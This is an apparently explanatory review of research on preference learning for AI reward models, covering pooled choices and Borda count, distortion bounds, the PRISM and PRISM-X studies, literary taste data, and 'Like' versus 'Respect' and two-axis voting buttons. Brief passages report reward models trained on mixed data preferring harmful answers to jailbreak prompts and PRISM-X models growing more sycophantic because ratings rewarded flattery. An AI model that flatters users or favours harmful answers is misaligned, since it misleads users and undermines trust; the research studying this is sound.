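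Whitfill and Slocum's data suggest that choices alone are a limited guide to how strongly people prefer an answer. A model trained on choices predicted how much people said they would pay for the better answer much less accurately than a model trained on such amounts did. The strength of a rater's preference also reflects only their own estimate of the stakes, which may be wrong.

### Pooling different people's choices

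Most reward models learn from many people, who may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be the rater's income, their mood or the instructions they received.

In one example, an assistant helps American high school students apply to college. The company that makes it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users are from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly harms the students who need the money.

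A developer can see from the pooled choices how many people prefer each answer but not how much is at stake for them. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 80% lose 0.5 because they find it irrelevant. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, so the assistant should mention the grant if the aim is to maximize average benefit. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them, 80% of choices favor the answer that leaves the grant out. The split would be the same if low-income users gained only 0.6, but mentioning the grant would then reduce the average benefit by 0.28.

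Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the learned scores rank answers in the same order as a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. For example, 60 of 100 raters might rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
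|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B wins** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C wins** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals, but B gets the highest score because it has the highest average. B could be a sensible compromise, since 40 people put A last and nobody puts B last. In that sense, a ranking gives a faint hint of how much people care. But the hint depends on which other answers are in the dataset. Without C, A would get the higher score, beating B by 60 to 40. Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60 who like A best pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would get the highest score.

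A single score can also hide disagreement completely. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Koriyama and Liang point out that giving each answer a single score cannot represent this kind of cycle. All three answers have a Borda count of 50%, so the reward model would give them equal scores.

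Siththaranjan and colleagues show that scores learned from pooled choices still rank answers by their average benefit when, roughly, people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Random slips by otherwise similar raters could fit this description. Opinions about the Pell Grant do not, because they vary far more than opinions about most other advice. The same researchers also prove that no method can recover the correct order in every case from people's choices alone, even with unlimited data.

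Average benefit is not the only reasonable goal, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than an average would. This hurts the low-income students, but it could protect everyone else from a small group with extreme and dangerous demands.

### Pooling two kinds of instruction

Hidden context can also come from the developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

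| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters' choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness** | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Harmlessness** | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Both** | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the model trained only for that, but it preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. The choices it learned from did not show which standard each rater had applied, or how much harmlessness should count when the two standards conflicted. The weight the model gave each standard therefore depended on how the developer had mixed the data and how often raters had chosen each kind of answer.

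Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. The range was wider where the two standards conflicted. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced how often one version of the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4% of cases, without making it worse at judging helpfulness. So choices can show that people are judging by different standards, even if they do not show how much each standard should count.

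### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit users can lose when a developer trains on pooled choices. They define a method's distortion as the best average benefit any available model could provide, divided by the average benefit from the model the method produces. They take the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average benefit they could have had.

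In their analysis, each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own values, which range from 0 to 1. A number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference and a large group with a weak one. For example, suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The average value of A is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other answer, so A is 2.5 times as good. The table shows how often people would choose A over one of the others.

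| β | Minority choosing A | Majority choosing A | Everyone choosing A | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 73% | 48% | 53% | 1.08 |
| **5** | 99% | 38% | 50% | 2.53 |
| **10** | 100% | 27% | 42% | 5.00 |
| **No random variation** | 100% | 0% | 20% | No limit |

When β is 5, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost exactly cancel. All the other answers also tie with one another, so the pooled choices don't distinguish A from them. If there are many answers, a method that chooses at random will almost always pick one worth 0.08.

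The table also shows that more reliable raters can be less informative. When β is 5, the majority choose A 38% of the time, and these apparent mistakes are evidence that they hardly care. If they always chose the answer they slightly preferred, their choices would look the same as those of people who cared intensely.

Standard RLHF can have more distortion than the minimum. With unlimited data and no penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion when β is 5 is more than 2.53 and at most about 6.4. If the assistant has to stay close to the original model, its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in pairwise comparisons, instead of giving each answer a score.

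Gölz and colleagues assume that developers can optimise the answer to each prompt separately. Pooling can therefore reduce the average benefit even without the kind of conflict between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum describe. The two problems can also occur together. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people enter their own prompts and choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues treat each combination of a user and a prompt as a separate case, and show that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. A model could rank highly by winning many trivial comparisons, even if it loses a few that matter a great deal.

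These are worst-case results, and losses in practice may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested several methods on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as a measure of benefit but gave each method only one simulated choice per person. The choices were random only in ties, so in theory the distortion could have been unlimited.

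The researchers looked at six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For each method, they recorded the distortion in the group that fared worst. Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix of coffees, had an average worst-group distortion of 1.28. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. The Nash learning mix was better than the equal mix for the population as a whole but worse for several of the groups. A new method that served different mixes to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08.

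A low-income student has more at stake in a grant than most people have in a cup of coffee, so this experiment may understate the problem for AI assistants. Brodkey and colleagues also required every mix to stay fairly close to an even split, which limited how badly any method could do. In a second test, they used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", and an AI model playing people of different ages and backgrounds rated them. The worst-group distortion was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method.

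Treating groups differently does not show how much each person cares, but it can make that information less necessary. If the college assistant knows which students have low incomes, it can tell only those students about the Pell Grant, so it doesn't have to weigh a large benefit for them against a small annoyance for others.

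## How stated importance compares with what people reward in AI answers

When people choose between answers, developers have to guess how much each quality matters to them unless they also ask. Participants in PRISM, a public dataset, described their priorities before chatting with AI models, so researchers can compare what people say matters to them with what they then reward. All of PRISM's questions about importance concern criterion weight, not item importance or stakes.

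### Asking about the same qualities three times

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, report data that they collected in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked about seven qualities: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values. Each participant went through four steps:

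1. Before talking to any model, they moved a slider to show how important each quality was to them in general.
2. They typed an opening message, read answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100.
3. They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, they went back to its first answer and scored how well it had performed on each quality.
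4. They also said how important each quality had been in choosing that answer over the others.

These steps correspond to the parts of the weighted sum that gave Ana and Ben the same score. Participants report their general weights in step 1, the total in step 2, and how good the answer seemed on each quality in step 3. In step 4 they report weights again, but for one particular choice.

PRISM therefore tests whether people conflate how well an answer does on a quality with how much that quality mattered to their choice. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe might find the chosen answer safe but not have chosen it for safety, because the other recipes were safe too. They should then give safety a high score for performance and a low score as a reason for their choice. If the two scores always rose and fell together, the extra question would add no information, and people would be conflating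 the two judgements even though the form asks for them separately.

Kirk and colleagues chose the 21 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in October 2023 and told all of them to keep their answers to about 50 words. The results therefore describe short answers from models that are now about three years old.

### Safe answers that people chose for other reasons

Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's scores across conversations and correlated them. People who thought their chosen answers were factual, fluent or helpful generally also said that these qualities had driven their choices. Creativity and diversity of viewpoints followed the same pattern, and values followed it less closely. The correlation for safety was much lower. The importance participants had stated in the survey correlated only weakly with either set of later scores.

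Chen and colleagues measured these patterns by reanalysing PRISM. The first three columns of the table show average scores out of 100. The last column shows how many standard deviations a participant's score for a quality as a reason tends to rise when they score the answer one standard deviation higher on that quality and the same on the other six.

| Quality | Stated importance | Performance of the chosen answer | Importance as a reason | Link between performance and reason |
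|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness** | 90 | 82 | 83 | 0.43 |
| **Factuality** | 89 | 79 | 79 | 0.47 |
| **Fluency** | 87 | 84 | 83 | 0.31 |
| **Safety** | 81 | 85 | 72 | 0.20 |
| **Diversity of viewpoints** | 76 | 69 | 66 | 0.58 |
| **Creativity** | 70 | 64 | 62 | 0.56 |
| **Values** | 54 | 74 | 67 | 0.49 |

Safety had the highest average score for performance but a much lower one as a reason for choosing an answer. For every other quality, the two averages were within about 7 points of each other. The most likely explanation is that most of the answers were safe, so safety rarely decided between them. Kirk and colleagues suggest other possible explanations, such as people saying they care about safety because it seems the right thing to tell a researcher, or caring about it in general but rarely discussing anything dangerous. Another is that people found none of the answers safe, but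 the average performance score of 85 makes this unlikely.

When every answer is safe, safety cannot explain why people choose one over another, however much they would miss it if it were gone. A developer who looked only at people's reasons for their choices might therefore wrongly conclude that safety matters little to them.

The case for asking separate questions is weaker for the other qualities, because their performance and reason scores were more closely related. Part of this agreement may come from the form, since participants answered both questions at the end of the conversation, about the same answer and in nearly the same words. They may also have worked out their reasons after the fact. A halo effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If participants had scored everything from a general impression, a high performance score for one quality should also have gone with higher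 reason scores for the others, but the average link between different qualities was only between 0.00 and 0.07.

### The features that ratings rewarded

The reasons people give are only self-reports, so Chen and colleagues used ratings to estimate revealed weights, or how much people reward each quality in practice. They analysed 29,347 first answers that 1,396 participants had rated in 7,978 conversations. They compared answers to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result. They used a computer to measure twelve features of each answer. Seven stood in for qualities in the survey, and the other five, including length, did not match any survey quality.

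The researchers then estimated how many points the rating changed with each feature, holding the other features, the model and the answer's position on screen constant. The table shows seven of the twelve features. A standard deviation here is the typical distance between an answer and the average for its prompt.

| Feature of the text | Quality it stood for | Rating points per standard deviation |
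|---|---|---|
| **Length** | None | +5.56 |
| **Similarity in meaning to the prompt** | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| **Lists, headings and bold text** | None | +1.93 |
| **Freedom from defects such as a cut-off ending** | Fluency | +1.58 |
| **Words of caution** | Safety | +0.05 |
| **Numbers and capitalised words** | Factuality | −0.51 |
| **Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI"** | None | −2.14 |

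Length had a larger effect than any other feature, even though nobody had asked participants about it and Kirk and colleagues had limited the length of answers partly to keep it from affecting preferences. Participants also preferred longer answers later in the conversation, when they compared two answers from the same model, but the effect was smaller, at 1.84 points. Kirk and colleagues had already found that longer answers and numbered lists tended to get higher scores and refusals lower ones, but the style features they examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

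The median answer was only 57 words, so a longer one may well have contained something useful that the others left out. These results therefore do not show that people enjoy padding. When the chosen answer was longer than its rivals, participants also tended to call it more factual and to think it covered more viewpoints. Someone who says that factual answers matter most and then rewards length may be consistent, if they judge how informative an answer is partly by its length. They could also be mistaken, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often were about assertive answers.

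### Do people reward what they call important?

Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who call a quality important give it more weight in their ratings. Many participants had rated nearly every quality close to the top of the scale, so the researchers used relative importance. From each score, they subtracted the person's average across the seven qualities, then divided by the person's standard deviation. Someone who gave factuality 95 and everything else 85 has the same profile as someone who gave factuality 60 and everything else 50. They left out 33 participants who had given all seven qualities the same score.

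They then let each person's weight on a quality depend on what that person had said in the survey:

weight for this person = average weight + γ × relative importance

γ (gamma) measures how many more rating points a quality earns from someone who ranks it one standard deviation higher among their priorities. If γ is zero, the survey answer doesn't help predict what the person rewards.

When the seven text features were used to measure the seven qualities, γ averaged 0.09 (p = 0.30). If there were no relationship, an average at least this far from zero would turn up about 30% of the time. The researchers also shuffled the survey answers among participants 1,000 times, and people's real answers did not match their ratings reliably better than the shuffled answers did. Only helpfulness showed some sign of a link, as people who rated it as more important gave somewhat more weight to similarity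 with the prompt.

The picture changed when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities differently. They compared three measures:

- **Single text feature.** This is the feature from the earlier test, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety.
- **Combination of text features.** This uses all twelve features, weighted by how well each one predicted participants' own scores for the quality.
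- **Other people's perceptions.** This is the average score that other participants gave the model's chosen answers for the quality. If they generally found a model's answers factual, all of that model's answers count as high in factuality.

The researchers built the last two measures from a random half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so no participant's own scores could produce a match. They also removed the part of each rater's perceptions that the rater's own priorities predicted. The table shows the average γ for each measure tested separately and for all three tested jointly, which isolates what each adds to the other two.

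| Measure of the qualities | Estimated separately | Estimated jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **Single text feature** | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| **Combination of text features** | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| **Other people's perceptions** | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who gave factuality priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as factual. The increase was small, less than one point on a 100-point scale for each step up in priority. The link was strongest for helpfulness and fluency, at about 1.5 and 1.4 in the joint estimate, and weakest for values, at about 0.2. One would expect this pattern if people broadly agree about which answers are well written but not about which reflect their values, since a model that suits one person's outlook may conflict with another's.

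### Requests for shorter or longer answers

Some participants commented on the length of answers, although the survey did not cover it. Participants wrote a few sentences of feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. About 7% of participants asked for a shorter answer at least once, and 24% asked for a longer or more detailed one.

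These requests matched the ratings. The researchers scored each participant by how much more often they asked for shorter answers than for longer ones in their *other* conversations. For each additional standard deviation on this score, the weight of length was 0.78 points lower, for example 4.8 instead of 5.6. The pattern held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just describing ratings they had already given. Relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about length.

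Oddly, a request written after a conversation had no detectable link to how the person had rated length in that conversation. An independent coder's judgements of 222 comments also suggested that the rules found only about a fifth of the requests, and that about a quarter of the comments they flagged were not requests. Even so, a specific comment such as "too long" seems to predict how someone will treat length better than seven general statements about what AI models should be like.

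The reasons people gave for their choices were a poor guide to such features. These reasons tracked participants' impressions of the same quality (0.55) far more closely than they tracked the matching text feature (0.03) or length (0.05). When people say they chose an answer because it was factual, a developer learns that it *seemed* factual to them. The developer has to measure length to find out whether it contributed to that impression.

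### Predicting the next choice

An AI company might hope to use stated importance to tailor answers to each user. Chen and colleagues tested how much knowing more about a person would help. They started with a pooled model, which uses the same weights for everyone, and used it to predict which of two answers a participant had rated higher in a conversation the model had not seen. It was right for 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then added different kinds of information.

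| Addition to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Survey priorities, using text features** | −0.23 |
| **Survey priorities, using other people's perceptions** | +0.02 |
| **Demographics and experience with AI** | −0.55 |
| **Reasons given in other conversations** | −0.17 |
| **Comments about features such as length in other conversations** | +0.13 |
| **The person's liking for particular models in other conversations** | +0.13 |
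| **No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model** | +1.11 |

In 1,000 pairs, the most useful personal information would correctly order about one more pair, while the better pooled model would correctly order about 11 more. Some additions made the predictions worse, which can happen when a model learns chance patterns that do not hold for new conversations. Only the comments had a 95% interval entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct these intervals for multiple comparisons.

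Although the gains were small, participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. The average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would mark longer answers down. These people are hard to identify from a median of six conversations each. Weights estimated separately from each half of a person's conversations hardly correlated. Simulations produced similarly low correlations even when the simulated people did differ, so longer histories might make personal information more useful.

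### Why the link looks so weak

People may not know what drives their ratings. Research on other kinds of judgement has found that people are only partly aware of what drives their judgements. But poor self-knowledge alone would not explain why the same survey answers matched one measure of the qualities and not another. People who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight, so they evidently knew something about their own preferences. PRISM cannot show whether participants realised how much they were rewarding length, because nobody asked them.

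Poor measures of the qualities are a more convincing explanation. The text feature for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so an answer that gives the daily limit of paracetamol as 40 grams scores the same as one that gives it as 4. Someone who cares deeply about factual answers therefore has no reason to prefer those that score higher on this feature. How factual an answer seemed to participants had almost no link to the feature (0.01), and how safe it seemed had no positive link to words of caution (−0.01). Only the features for fluency and diversity of viewpoints clearly tracked the impressions they were supposed to represent.

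However, other people's perceptions may have done better partly because they were averaged. An average over many raters contains less random error than a measurement of one text, so it can show a clearer link even if it is no closer to what people mean by "factual". The combination of text features should in principle have been close to people's impressions, but it predicted new participants' impressions badly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Its weaker result could therefore reflect noise.

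Averaging raises another doubt, because models with a good reputation for one quality tended to have a good reputation for all of them. The average correlation between qualities across the 21 models was 0.92. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of each model's reputation that all seven qualities shared, the average γ was still above zero, at 0.29. When they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as importance of safety with a reputation for creativity, the average γ was −0.06. General quality therefore cannot account for the whole link, although the link to specific qualities may be weaker than the figure of 0.93 suggests.

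Participants rewarded length more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and they penalised refusals less in controversial conversations. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, and a single slider position about AI models in general cannot capture that variation. These differences in context do not explain why the three measures disagree, though, since the researchers applied all of them to the same conversations.

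This evidence suggests that people's stated priorities are still informative. A developer could reasonably use them to choose between models with different reputations, but not to decide how long an answer should be. It is still unclear how much of the difference between the measures comes from bad text features and how much comes from averaging. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help answer this, in which researchers vary qualities separately from features such as length and ask people about both before they see any answers.

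The findings are observational. The study did not randomly vary how long or factual the answers were, so a feature may predict ratings only because it occurs alongside something else people like. Participants scored qualities only for the answer they had chosen and stated their priorities only once. They were crowdworkers in short sessions, whose habits may differ from those of people using an assistant for their own purposes. The study is a working paper that has not completed peer review. The researchers planned the test of single text features in advance but added the comparison of the three measures and the analysis of length requests later, so those two results especially need confirmation from new data.

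### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. They had trained versions of a small Llama model on the original PRISM ratings. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred each model's first answer (chance would be 25%) and how they rated their whole conversation with it compared with their conversation with the unchanged model.

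| Model | First answer preferred | Difference in rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 22.0% | – |
| **Trained on everyone's ratings** | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| **Also adapted to the participant's own ratings** | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| **Given a written description of the participant** | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings. Adapting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points, and when participants ranked the models after the conversation, the difference between the two trained versions was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also found that personal information improved their predictions only slightly. Both studies use the PRISM ratings, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

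The model given a written description of each participant comes closest to a test of stated importance. For some participants, the description only listed demographic details, while for others it included an AI-written summary based partly on what they had said they wanted from AI in the original study. This model did worse than the unchanged one, but it also gave the shortest answers, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would prefer a first answer by 1.57. After the researchers accounted for length, the disadvantage was no longer statistically significant in people's choices and rankings. The prompts and models were also fairly basic, so the result is weak evidence about how useful stated priorities could be.

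Kirk and colleagues help rule out one explanation for the weak link, that people's stated priorities keep changing. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This figure may overstate how stable their priorities were, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. 47% of participants also edited the text, but most changes were small.

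Their judgements of particular models were less consistent. In PRISM-X, participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, even though both judgements were about the same conversations. Some of the gap between stated importance and ratings must come from this inconsistency, which no survey of priorities could predict.

PRISM-X gives further evidence that people reward qualities missing from the list of priorities. An AI model graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings rose by about 2.3 points for each additional point of sycophancy, after the researchers accounted for length and three other traits. The trained models were half a point more sycophantic than the others. Flattery was not among the seven qualities in the PRISM survey, and it seems unlikely that many people would have called it important.

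### Readers who chose between pieces of fiction

Six conversations may be too few to learn someone's taste. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices from each person. In the study, 60 readers each answered 34 questions about their reading, including how important they found twelve qualities such as original style, rich characters and a gripping plot. Each reader then chose the better text in 100 pairs of short literary extracts, most written by people and the rest by AI models.

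The researchers trained a small language model on 90 of one reader's choices and used it to predict that reader's other choices. It was right 75.8% of the time, and about 70% when trained on only 15 choices. Predicting which of two texts most of their readers would prefer was harder, with 67.7% accuracy. The survey answers contained some relevant information, but a model that used them along with the choices did not necessarily predict better than one trained on a single reader's choices.

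LiteraryTaste supports part of Chen and colleagues' reading, because stated importance again did little to help predict choices. But past choices helped much more than past ratings did in PRISM, perhaps because each reader supplied so many of them, or because tastes in fiction differ more than tastes in short factual answers.

The comparison between survey answers and choices also has the same weakness as the text features in PRISM. Each extract was only about 150 words long, and Chung and colleagues set out to study style and content that readers could judge from a short passage. Readers who most value rich characters and a gripping plot would have had little chance to show it in their choices.

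## Votes, likes and button labels on online platforms

The PRISM survey asked people about their priorities in general, whereas online platforms mostly collect judgements of single items, such as a comment, an article or a video. The wording on a button affects what a click means. The table lists some labels and questions that platforms and researchers have used, with the judgement each comes closest to recording.

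| Where | Label or question | Closest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **News comment sections** | "Like" | Liking or agreement |
| **An experiment with news comments** | "Respect" | Approval of a comment or its author |
| **Articles in the *Tampa Bay Times*** | "Important" | Item importance |
| **Comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum** | Should more people see this? | Value of the contribution |
| **The same comments** | Do you agree with this? | Agreement |
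| **Tournesol, a site for comparing videos** | Which video is more "important and actionable"? | Item importance, combined with practical use |
| **Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X** | Is this note helpful? | Approval |
| **A survey about tweets** | Do you want to see tweets like this? | Liking |

Even a familiar label can have several meanings. A 2013 report from the Center for Media Engagement, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, drew on a survey of 123 people who had clicked "Like" or "Recommend" on a news or political opinion site. Their reasons included sharing information, marking a good article and expressing agreement. A site's click count combines clicks made for all of these reasons.

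### Replacing "Like" with "Respect"

In *Engaging News Project Results*, Stroud (2013) argued that the word "Like" makes people think about whether they agree or approve, which may make their reactions to political comments more partisan. In *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco (2017) tested whether a different word would change how people behave.

The researchers recruited 780 adults in the United States. Participants answered questions about either gay rights or right-to-work laws, which let employees keep a job without paying union dues. They then read a news story on the same topic, followed by four left-leaning and four right-leaning comments. Everyone who read a given story saw the same comments with the same number of clicks beside them. Only the button label differed. It read "Like" for a third of participants, "Recommend" for another third and "Respect" for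 the rest. The researchers recorded the clicks in the background.

People were generally more likely to click on comments that shared their view. The next table shows how strong this tendency was for right-leaning comments, using regression coefficients from the Center's report. A coefficient of zero would mean that people who shared the comments' view clicked no more often than people who opposed it. The researchers measured opinions on the two topics differently, so the coefficients are comparable only within a row.

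| Topic of the right-leaning comments | "Like" | "Recommend" | "Respect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right-to-work laws** | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| **Gay rights** | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On right-to-work laws, "Respect" weakened the link between opinion and clicking by about two-thirds compared with "Like". On gay rights the link almost disappeared, because supporters of gay rights clicked "Respect" on opposing comments more often than they clicked the other buttons. The evidence on gay rights is weaker because the difference between "Respect" and "Like" was significant only at the 10% level, although the difference between "Respect" and "Recommend" was significant at the usual 5% level.

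The effect did not extend to left-leaning comments. On right-to-work laws, the label made no difference to how people clicked on these comments. On gay rights, people clicked "Respect" on them 1.69 times on average, compared with 1.13 times for "Recommend" and 1.02 for "Like". The increase occurred whatever people's own views were, so "Respect" attracted more clicks without making them less partisan. Results for "Recommend" were closer to "Respect" on one topic and to "Like" on the other.

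Stroud and colleagues claim an effect from the "Respect" button only "in some instances". UT Austin News' *‘Respect’ Button is Better for Democracy Than ‘Like’ Button, Study Finds* reports that some participants were up to 50% more willing to click "Respect" on opposing comments. This is the largest figure in the article and an upper limit, not an average. People spent about 130 seconds on the comments whichever button they saw, so the extra clicks did not come from longer visits.

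The experiment shows that changing one word on a button can change how many people click it and which people do, even when the comments are identical, so a site that changes its label can't safely compare the new totals with the old ones. Respect is still a form of endorsement, though, and it can differ from importance. Someone might respect a courteous comment that adds nothing, or find a rude one important because it exposes a conflict of interest. Each participant also saw only one label, so the study cannot show whether the same person would respect a comment they disliked.

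The *Tampa Bay Times* let readers click "Important", "Inspiring" or "Sad" on its articles. A reader could mark a report about a fatal flood as important without appearing to like the flood. Stroud and colleagues did not test an "Important" button, so their results do not show whether people would use it for articles they disagree with. If readers could click only one button, someone who found the flood report both important and sad could record only one of those judgements. A missing click would be ambiguous, like a missing heart in Meta's chatbot data.

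### Voting on value and agreement separately

Two discussion forums use two-axis voting, which lets people make both judgements about the same comment. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, introduced it first. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, adopted it for all new comment threads about two months later. Every comment there has a value vote, which users call karma, and an agreement vote.

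On the EA Forum, an upvote on value means the voter appreciates the comment and thinks more people should see it, while a separate agreement vote records whether they agree with it. Only the value vote affects the author's reputation and the order of comments. A reader can therefore upvote a careful criticism of a charity they support and also mark that they disagree with it. If enough people do the same, the criticism appears near the top of the discussion and its author gains reputation, even though those voters disagree with it.

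Users can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one on either axis. Strong votes from people with a high reputation count for more, so a total of 12 does not mean 12 people voted.

Whether more people should see a comment and whether it deserves attention are similar questions, but their answers can differ. A comment that points out a broken link deserves the author's attention, but nobody else needs to see it once the author fixes the link. The EA Forum's definition also combines appreciation with visibility. Someone who doesn't appreciate an insulting comment from a charity's director may still think donors should see it, and it is unclear from the definition how they should vote.

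LessWrong's early wording was even closer to endorsement. When the site launched the system, the text that appeared over the value vote used the words "like" and "dislike". Some users wanted to replace them with "approve" and "disapprove", and others with a statement about wanting to see more or less of this kind of comment. People who read the label literally could have recorded liking on one axis and agreement on the other, without recording importance.

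### Objections from the people who had to vote

Some users doubted that anyone needed two votes. One EA Forum user could not imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment but wanting more people to see it. Another user replied that this comment was a good example, because it made a sensible argument for a position the second user did not hold. The first user was unconvinced and said that their own two votes would nearly always go the same way. Others were already tired of losing karma for giving useful information that supported an unpopular conclusion.

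One LessWrong user was also concerned about effort, saying that a single vote required much less thought and that making two judgements per comment would add up over a day of reading. Another user had proposed a single button with four directions, which would record value and agreement in one click. This would save time but force every voter to take a position on both questions. A different user pointed out that separate votes let someone upvote an expert's explanation without claiming to know whether it is correct.

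Authors also found the totals hard to interpret. One described a score of +8 for value and −9 for agreement, with no way to tell how many people had voted on each axis, and said that such scores made them want to stop commenting. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, partly addressed this by showing the ratio of agreement to disagreement, such as 10:1. Some EA Forum users preferred percentages. Either format needs the number of voters beside it, since 75% agreement among four people is much weaker evidence of a shared opinion than 75% among forty.

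Readers often can't tell what an agreement vote applies to, such as when the voter accepts only three of a comment's five claims. Users suggested that commenters could state a central claim for people to vote on, or post each claim as a separate reply. An agreement vote on an AI answer would have the same weakness if the answer gave the right dose of a medicine but the wrong interval between doses.

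Users also disagreed about whether agreement votes should affect which comments appear first. One LessWrong user thought they should, because a correct comment is more worth recommending than an incorrect one. Another replied that this depends on the purpose of the discussion. When someone asks a factual question, readers mainly want the right answer, but when people are exploring a topic, an argument they haven't considered may be more useful than a statement they already accept. Keeping the two votes separate lets a site use different rules in these cases, although LessWrong and the EA Forum both left agreement out of the ranking.

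Some users also worried that the new button would replace written replies. A person who clicks "disagree" may feel they have made their point and never explain why they disagree. A developer who added an agreement vote to a chatbot might likewise receive fewer written comments.

### Why value and agreement rise together

An EA Forum user looking for unusual comments found a strong positive relationship between comments' value scores (karma) and their agreement scores. Other users discussed three possible explanations, each with different implications for whether both votes are worth collecting.

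The first is bias. People may intend to judge a comment's contribution to the discussion but rate it more highly because they agree with it. This kind of halo effect would make the value vote partly a second agreement vote.

Whether a claim is true could also affect both votes. People are more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one, and true claims tend to be more useful, so the two votes could rise together even if everyone judged value and agreement separately and fairly.

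Audience size could produce the relationship even if the two judgements were unrelated. Suppose 30% of each comment's readers upvote it for value and 20% vote that they agree with it, independently of their value votes. A comment with 20 readers would score about 6 for value and 4 for agreement, and one with 1,000 readers would score about 300 and 200. The totals would correlate almost perfectly, although a reader's value vote would not help predict their agreement vote. This example involves neither bias nor truth, which counts against one user's suggestion that audience size might be reducible to the first two explanations.

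Strong votes could add to the effect, because one user with a high reputation can raise both totals by several points by casting a strong vote on each axis. Another reader pointed out that, because of these weights, a higher agreement score does not necessarily mean that more people agree.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need each person's two votes on each comment and a record of who had read it. Dividing the scores by the number of readers would remove most of the effect of audience size. Comparing people who had read the same comment would be better, because the size of its audience and whether it is actually true are the same for all of them. If those who agreed with the comment were also more likely to upvote its value, neither factor could be the reason.

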